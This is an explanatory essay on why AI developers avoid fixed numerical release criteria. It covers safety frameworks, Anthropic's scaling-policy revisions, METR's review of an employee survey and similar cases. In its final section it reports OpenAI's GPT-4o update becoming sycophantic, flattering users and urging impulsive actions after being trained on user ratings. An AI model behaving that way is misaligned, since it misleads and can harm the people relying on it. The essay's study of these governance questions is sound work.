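# Why AI safety teams resist fixed, quantified release criteria

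## What a quantified release criterion is, and how release decisions are made now

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and someone must then decide whether the results are good enough. A *release criterion* is a condition that an AI system must meet before its developer deploys it. A quantified criterion states that condition as a number, such as a test score, a failure rate or a probability of harm. Aviation regulators have used such criteria for decades, but they are rare in AI, where the people who decide whether a model is safe to release often prefer to make an overall judgment based on everything they know.

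To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, Heron, would help an untrained person make a pathogen. The developer runs three tests. Heron answers 62% of the questions on a written test about fixing failed laboratory protocols. In a trial, novices with access to Heron finish 1.3 times as many steps of a harmless practice protocol as novices with only a search engine. With its safeguards switched on, Heron gives a useful answer to 3 out of 100 forbidden questions.

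In March, before this testing began, the company wrote down that it would release Heron only if the results were below 60% on the written test, below 1.5 times in the trial, and below 5 in 100 on the forbidden questions. Heron is over the limit on the written test, so the company can't release it under this rule. Someone who knows no biology could read the results and reach the same decision. This is a *fixed rule*, a procedure set in advance that turns given evidence into the same decision whoever applies it.

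The same results could instead go to five specialists, who are asked whether to release Heron. One knows that a fifth of the written test leaked onto the web with its answers, so 62% probably overstates what Heron can do. Another reports that an outside tester got round the safeguards in two days with a trick that the hundred forbidden questions do not cover. They discuss the evidence and vote. This is *holistic judgement*, a decision in which people weigh all the evidence together without a stated formula. The specialists could use facts that the March rule left out. If Heron had scored 58%, the rule would have released it with the outside tester's trick still working. But five other specialists might have voted the other way, and if the launch was due on Thursday, nobody reading the minutes could be sure how much the deadline had influenced the vote.

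### Wording, timing and force

Heron's rule differs from Heron's panel in three ways: it is stated in numbers, it was set before the results were known, and it binds the company. Debates about "quantified criteria" tend to conflate these features, but each can be changed separately. The company could have stated its limit in words: Heron must give novices no significant help. It could have kept the numbers but chosen them in June, after seeing the 62% result, when 65% might have seemed a sensible limit. Or it could have kept both the numbers and the March date but used the result only to inform the decision, by reporting the 62% in a memo to the chief executive.

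Developers answer these questions in different combinations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveys twelve developers' *safety frameworks*, their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Meta's framework sets a threshold in advance, in words, and specifies the response. A model that gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack falls under the heading "Do not release". Magic, which builds coding models, chose a number in advance, but exceeding it requires further work and does not block a release outright. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops such models much further or deploys them publicly.

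Someone can object to one of these features and accept the others. An evaluator who distrusts the written test will object to the number. An engineer who expects next year's model to be unlike this year's will object to setting the threshold now. An executive may accept both and object only to being bound. These objections need different remedies. A better test, for example, would address the evaluator's objection but not the executive's.

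An *override* is a human decision to depart from what a fixed rule recommends. If a company allows overrides freely, its rule is only advice. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* when people prefer human judgement to a formula even after seeing that the formula does better. The term does not apply to Heron's specialists as described, because nobody in the story knows whether the rule or the panel is right more often.

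### Thresholds, rule-outs and safety cases

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts thresholds by what they measure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its briefs are a good guide to what those companies will say jointly. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Some developers also use *outcome-based thresholds*, for which they choose a particular disaster and assess whether the model would make it possible.

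Risk thresholds are normal in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that American aviation limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. The Forum calls these a compromise because they are closer to actual harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is a proxy for risk. Heron's 62% would be the same whether laboratory supplies were easy or hard to buy, but the danger would differ.

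A *rule-out* is a finding, from tests or argument, that a model is below a capability threshold. For weak models it can be nearly mechanical. According to the passages that METR collected, the technology company G42 presumes a model is below the threshold if it does worse on the relevant public tests than an outside model that evaluators have already judged to be definitely below it. This method fails for stronger models because the tests become *saturated*, which means that models score too high for the tests to separate safe from dangerous ability. For example, once every new model gets 95% on a biology exam, a score of 95% is no longer evidence that a model is below the threshold.

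Failing to rule out a dangerous ability is a weaker conclusion than finding that a model has it, and the two can come weeks apart. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out abilities at the level it calls Critical in its forthcoming model Astra. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

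Any test used to decide releases is also subject to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If Heron's release depends on a hundred forbidden questions, its developers can train it to refuse those hundred, and the outside tester's trick will work as well as before.

Two other instruments often come up in arguments about release. A *checklist* is a list of steps or conditions that someone must confirm before work continues. It may contain no numbers, but it is written in advance, and an organisation can make it binding. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include numbers, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the argument holds. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers designed safety cases for mature technical systems, and that they are less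 useful where risks are numerous or hard to model. Developers have adopted them anyway. Google DeepMind's framework requires one for a model that has reached certain capability thresholds, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

### How developers draw the line

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one. By December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks, all but three of which (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) had capability thresholds. Most developers define these thresholds in words. METR identifies only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, "unlike most others". Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding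 of the risks is still developing.

Some of the thresholds stated in words include figures. One of OpenAI's tests for critical self-improvement is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The figure makes the definition of the ability more precise, but it doesn't set an evaluation score at which anyone must conclude that a model has the ability.

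METR's survey covers documents, so it is good evidence of what companies have promised but not of what they do. It has also become outdated quickly. The survey quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's running list, *Published company policies*, now has version 3.1, after a rewrite that moved away from preset thresholds. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

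Crossing a capability threshold does not usually rule out release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two tests in sequence. Evaluators ask whether the model has the dangerous ability, and if it does, someone asks whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy anyway. The second test is worded even more loosely than the first. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, introduces its conditions for acceptable risk with the words "if, for example", and allows security below the recommended level where the company "otherwise" assesses it as adequate.

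The room for interpretation that such words leave is easiest to see in biology, where the companies agree most. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports a near-consensus that the threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The companies' own versions as of mid-2025 were as follows.

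| Developer | How much help | Help to whom | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | a non-expert | other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | people with basic science backgrounds | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | a low-resourced actor | no baseline stated |
| Meta | "sufficient" capabilities | small groups of low or moderate skill | existing tools and resources |
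| Microsoft (High) | "meaningful uplift" | a medium-skilled actor | currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI (High) | "meaningful" assistance | novices with basic technical training | tools available in 2021 |

Heron's novices finished 1.3 times as many steps as the comparison group. Readers could disagree about whether that is significant, depending on how cautious they are, without misreading any of the six thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, so developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable. It says this subjectivity makes it hard to compare companies, and suggests that agreeing on a meaning may be useful.

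Agreement on "significant" would not be enough to produce a fixed rule, because the rule also depends on the baseline in the right-hand column. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, which is a fixed baseline, while Amazon compares against whatever is publicly available, which changes as public tools improve. A moving baseline is only partly set in advance, since each new model faces an easier comparison than the last even if the wording stays the same. The Forum calls the result "risk creep": many models each add a little risk, none crosses a line, and the total grows. But a developer that keeps to a fixed baseline may hold back a model while rivals with weaker safeguards release theirs.

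No single test is likely to show whether a model has crossed the biosafety threshold, so the Forum recommends a "holistic assessment approach" that draws on written benchmarks, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and trials with novices. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination of results is needed. Two companies could therefore agree on the threshold, the baseline and every test score, and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

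A model may come close to the risk threshold in biology, cyberattack and manipulation all at once, and someone has to combine these findings into one decision. Risk managers in other fields can weight the risks and add them, or accept an increase in one risk if others fall by at least as much in total. Ziosi and colleagues found that in AI frameworks, this aggregation and the criteria for it are "often absent or left implicit". They consider it unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some developers stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others call for stronger safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that would allow for errors in the tests.

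Developers are still interested in shared numbers. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits remain a proposal, and perplexity would be only one of several measures.

### Who decides

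In most frameworks that name a decision-maker, someone other than the people who run the tests makes the final decision. Usually a safety team assesses the model, an officer or committee makes a recommendation, and executives approve or refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes the recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide on the basis of a written recommendation. Amazon's evaluators report any threshold crossing to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leadership decides whether to go ahead. At Meta, a leadership team approves the model or asks for more tests or safeguards. Cohere's chief executive has delegated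 the decision to the chief scientist, and Naver sends it to the board or the board's risk committee.

OpenAI has added steps to its release process since its run of incidents in 2026. According to its November account, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

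A company and its safety team may want different things. A team that has just found something worrying might welcome a threshold set in advance, because it would not have to argue about the launch date. The same team might also dread being bound by its tests, knowing how crude they are. Executives might welcome a number they can announce but resist one that can stop a launch. OpenAI's framework lets leaders reject the advice they receive, though that is not evidence that they have done so. Where a framework uses a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" instead of a number, the wording doesn't show whether the evaluators, the lawyers or the chief executive asked for that latitude.

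## Anthropic's move away from preset thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has explained in unusual detail why it gave up its own release criteria. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first document of its kind from any AI company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of what the company changed in each version, usually with its reasons.

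Heron's rule was numerical, preset and binding all at once. Anthropic's policy has combined these features differently over time.

| Versions | What was numerical | What was preset | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A 50% success rate on autonomy tasks; a three-month testing deadline; a sixfold safety buffer | Thresholds, kinds of test, and detailed safeguards for the next level | A promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
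| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Mainly the testing schedule | Thresholds and the aims of the safeguards, but no longer the tests | The same promise, which also covered doubtful cases |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | A doubling of the pace of AI progress | Thresholds, with recommended safeguards for the whole industry | Regular public reports; delays only in certain situations involving competitors |

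### The 50% score

Under the 2023 policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models it had then and ASL-3 for more capable ones. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, as it explained when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

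One trigger for ASL-3 was a model succeeding on 50% of the tasks in an appendix, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would count this as an early sign of autonomous self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. Anyone could check whether a score was above 50%, but Anthropic called the tests "warning sign" evaluations and offered the appendix's five tasks only as placeholders, which it expected to change substantially.

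The wording caused a dispute once Anthropic had tested a real model. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, the company described 50% on a set of five tasks as a "yellow line", its staff's term for a score above which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. They deliberately set a yellow line below the red line, the point at which a model definitely has the ability. An outside critic objected that the company had turned a trigger into a mere warning. The critic argued that under the 2023 text, a model that scored 50% was an ASL-3 model, and nobody had discretion to decide otherwise. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology differed, because crossing a yellow line should trigger the next level of safeguards.

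A third reader checked the text and concluded that the 50% applied to a whole class of tasks of the right difficulty, not to the five examples. On that reading, Anthropic hadn't changed its rule, but it had either chosen a poor warning test or decided, without saying so, that the five tasks were easy for their class. The critic withdrew the charge. Anthropic acknowledged an ambiguity about whether it could replace the placeholder tasks without amending the policy. The 50% threshold was the closest any version came to a fixed rule, but the tasks themselves weren't fixed, and well-informed readers still disagreed about what a score of 50% required.

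### From tests to arguments

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new version also turned the 50% autonomy trigger into a "checkpoint". Reaching it prompted more testing but no longer automatically required stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities did not call for ASL-3.

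At the same time, Anthropic replaced two other numbers in its 2023 policy with general requirements. The policy had included a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of ability, and had set aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Anthropic wrote that new research could make such details obsolete and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

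Most of the numbers that remained in the policy concerned procedure. The policy now required a full assessment after six months of improvements to a model, or after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The earlier deadline was three months, and Anthropic had once missed it by three days. The company found that the short deadline made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Critics complained that the new version would let Anthropic relax its criteria as its models improved. The policy does allow this, because it leaves the choice of test until later.

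But version 2.0 and its successors also put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't show that the model is sufficiently below it. The company still makes a holistic judgement, but the default is set in advance. Five specialists who disagreed about Heron would have to treat it as dangerous, however good the arguments on each side.

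Anthropic applied the default in May 2025. It could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk from its newest models was low, so it activated ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that the risk was high. In the same month it narrowed what those safeguards had to achieve. Until then the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but an outsider can't tell from the log whether the company had rethought the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet.

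### Version 3.0 and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Until then, a single list of thresholds and safeguards had served both as Anthropic's rule for itself and as its proposal for everyone else. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the two. One column of its main table lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

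Anthropic also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses how dangerous its models are overall. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic calls for developers to make a "strong argument" for safety and no longer lists specific controls for future models. It acknowledges that this creates a difficulty, because two developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like.

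In its announcement Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its main example, its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, since a model can pass them without being much use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic called this condition a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

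Another reason was that governments, especially the American federal government, had turned towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. The last was that one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which concluded that this level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

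Anthropic dropped its commitment partly because test results were ambiguous, but also because of the safeguards the commitment required and the prospect of pausing alone. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to assume the worst when tests were inconclusive, and it had done so in 2025 at what it described as a reasonable cost. At higher levels, the same rule would have meant stopping development, possibly for years, while competitors continued. Ambiguous results also made the commitment less useful. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and "we can't rule it out" is weak evidence for that purpose.

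### Karnofsky's account

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives a first-hand account of working under the old rules. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing to rewrite its policy the next month. He led the work on version 3.0, so he is defending his own design. He also describes pressures inside the company that its official announcement leaves out.

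Karnofsky thinks the commitments sometimes worked. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models resist *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to answer forbidden questions) about chemical and biological weapons. This needed cooperation from people across the company who had other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to run, and someone had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort.

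He is less satisfied with the effect on security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, staff concentrated on a few measures, above all limits on how much data could leave the company's systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that focusing on model theft drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed they had to prevent technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

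He bases several objections to strict commitments on this experience. When the people who must carry out a rule think it unreasonable, they may work hard to follow its wording but neglect its purpose. The extra work often falls on the employees who care most about safety and takes them away from what should be their top priorities. A rule that is very burdensome but reduces risk only slightly may also turn colleagues and the public against safety policies in general.

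Karnofsky's most serious objection is that the commitments put pressure on the people judging what the models can do. Two thresholds in the old policy, one for help to state weapons programmes and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, would have called for protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing or something close to it. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company great damage and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. This is one person's testimony, but he was advising on these decisions,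 and the hazard he describes is familiar wherever an honest report harms the person who makes it.

Karnofsky objects mainly to binding commitments, not to numbers. He still favours specific lists of safeguards where people understand the problem well, as he thinks they do at ASL-3. He also wants companies to announce ambitious goals in public, and he expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be a strong enough incentive to meet them. He rejects a promise, made well in advance, that one company will stop at a given line whatever its competitors do. He can imagine circumstances in which it should stop, but he has "very low confidence" that he could define them, because they depend on the political situation and on what evidence other people would find convincing. A better test would address part of this objection, since clear proof of danger might persuade others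 to act, but it would not make the required security achievable or keep competitors from carrying on.

### How 16 employees ruled out a threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented example of what replaced the preset tests. One concern was that the model could automate scientific research, particularly AI research, which might then advance faster than anyone could make it safe. Under the October 2024 approach, Anthropic could have relied on its tests of autonomous work to show that the model was well below that level of capability. But most of those tests were saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

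METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, drawing partly on internal material that Anthropic shared. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

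That last statement was inaccurate. One of the five did not directly answer the question in the follow-ups, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report and removed the point from its updated review.

METR's main criticism of the survey was that its lowest possible answer was "<50%". Suppose all 16 employees thought the model had a 40% chance of being able to replace a junior researcher. They would all have ticked "unlikely", just as they would have if they had thought the chance was 1%. A company needs to tell these two cases apart before it can conclude that a catastrophic risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

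METR also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of what AI does for their own work, especially when they had to judge the upper limit of what a model could do and had not used it for long. METR considered both problems significant.

METR rated the sample size, the framing and the follow-ups as minor issues. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", its opening line told employees that their answers would help to rule that level in or out, and the key question sat in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". All of this could encourage people to understate what the model could do. The follow-ups went only to people whose answers implied higher risk, so any corrections could only lower the apparent risk. An employee who had ticked "unlikely" while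 imagining too hard a threshold would have kept that answer. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees who were followed up with, although METR had received only summaries of the conversations.

The argument would have had gaps even with a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. METR found this plausible but wanted the company to argue for it explicitly. METR also pointed out that progress might become dangerously fast even if AI did not replace researchers, for example if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction.

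METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and by the time of the review the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report. The holistic judgement was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it arrived after release, and a company cannot rely on such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

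The survey is only weak evidence of the pressure that Karnofsky described, because the question about entry-level researchers matched the lower of the two research thresholds in version 2.2. Reaching that threshold would have triggered a requirement for ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned models, not a pause. Still, the procedure had few defences against such pressure, if there was any. The number of "likely" answers needed for a crossing had not been agreed, and five out of 16 did not count as one.

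### Trust and motivated reasoning

Critics of version 3.0 argue that Anthropic broke a promise and that the new policy relies too much on the company's good intentions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments. But he argues that people had relied on those commitments in making important decisions, and that abandoning them makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. In a companion post, *Dive Into The Details* (2026), he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and finds little in it that would constrain Anthropic. He says its central principle is trust, because it rests on flexibility and "strong argument" and the company can change it at any time.

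Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and METR's original 2023 proposal included an escape clause for a company whose competitors raced ahead. Some employees nevertheless presented the policy as binding. A commenter under Karnofsky's post recalls hearing this from Anthropic staff more than a dozen times, and reports that staff also dismissed warnings that the ASL-4 security goals were unachievable. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing.

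Vague standards may invite motivated reasoning, because people who want to release a model will find them easier to satisfy than precise ones. An executive who needs Heron on sale by Thursday can't turn 62% into 58%, but can easily come to believe that an argument is "strong". Karnofsky calls this concern "fair as far as it goes", but replies that AI changes quickly, and a company that binds itself too early may have to do things that no longer help safety. He adds that it is easier to be honest in a Risk Report if admitting danger doesn't trigger a drastic penalty. He also expects outsiders to judge companies by comparing their published reports, regardless of how their policies are worded.

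This reply is right that binding rules have a real cost, but it doesn't solve the problem the critics raise. The old policy created an incentive to find that a model was below the line, while under the new one a company can admit that its model is dangerous and then persuade itself that releasing it is justified anyway. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation leans heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. But these rules only cover who decides and what they must publish, and don't specify how much risk is too much.

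Early evidence suggests that the nonbinding goals can produce work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was specific and preset, with a deadline, and meeting it is consistent with Karnofsky's view that a target need not be binding to be useful. However, Anthropic chose a goal that it was already moderately confident of reaching, and it graded the result itself.

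GovAI had mixed views on the change. It thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also welcomed the new reports, although they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The threshold that Anthropic met

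Anthropic still used some numbers in its thresholds in 2026. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for automated research as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and wrote in the log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In May it also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February wording referred to "significantly" helping a capable team, while the later wording covers models that could substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is more specific but still contains no test score.

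Under the July definition, a company would cross the research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, two years of such growth would happen in one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice as much input does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

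METR tried to measure this in the autumn by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's baseline is not exactly the one in the policy, but if it were, the estimate would fall just short of the threshold and the interval would extend well to either side of it. A numerical threshold therefore still leaves a zone of ambiguity. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

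Anthropic reached its own decision a few days later, in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. In the 2 November version, described in Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), the company warned that it might be approaching the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this filing alongside the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

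As Zinner observes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The difference may matter in practice, because version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report once the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. A finding about future models does not obviously trigger that requirement. The company's promise to delay development, however, also applies when it "will imminently develop" such a model, provided it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, which someone still has to judge.

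The November decision fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid about danger when candour does not force it to stop. After the requirement to stop had gone, Anthropic declared a threshold met because of what it expected from future models, although it did not think its newest released model had crossed it. But there are other possible explanations. METR had just published its findings, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

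On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 of its policy promises to delay development and deployment if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if those competitors all have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The policy also leaves the company free to pause in other circumstances. Karnofsky had written in February that a pause might one day be right, but that he had little confidence in his ability to define the conditions reliably enough for a commitment.

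## Release decisions at OpenAI, xAI and other developers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had done well on tests but had made some expert testers uneasy. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

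### What the tests of GPT-4o missed

OpenAI used automated tests to measure such updates on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to each new model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it.

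The automated tests of the April update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its launch process didn't test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective reports. It launched the update, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

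Safety staff can reasonably take this case as a reason to distrust metrics, including passing scores on later releases. The update had changed training to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the result partly by thumbs-up ratings from other users in an A/B test. A model trained to please users will do well on that measure, so the test was not an independent check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

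The same case can also support an argument for fixed rules. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy. If it had tested for it, with a limit set in advance, the update might have failed without anyone having to defend an intuition. The decision to launch was a holistic judgement that turned out badly, because people gave good scores more weight than their colleagues' unease. As with Anthropic's staff survey, nobody had agreed beforehand how many doubts would be enough to change the outcome.

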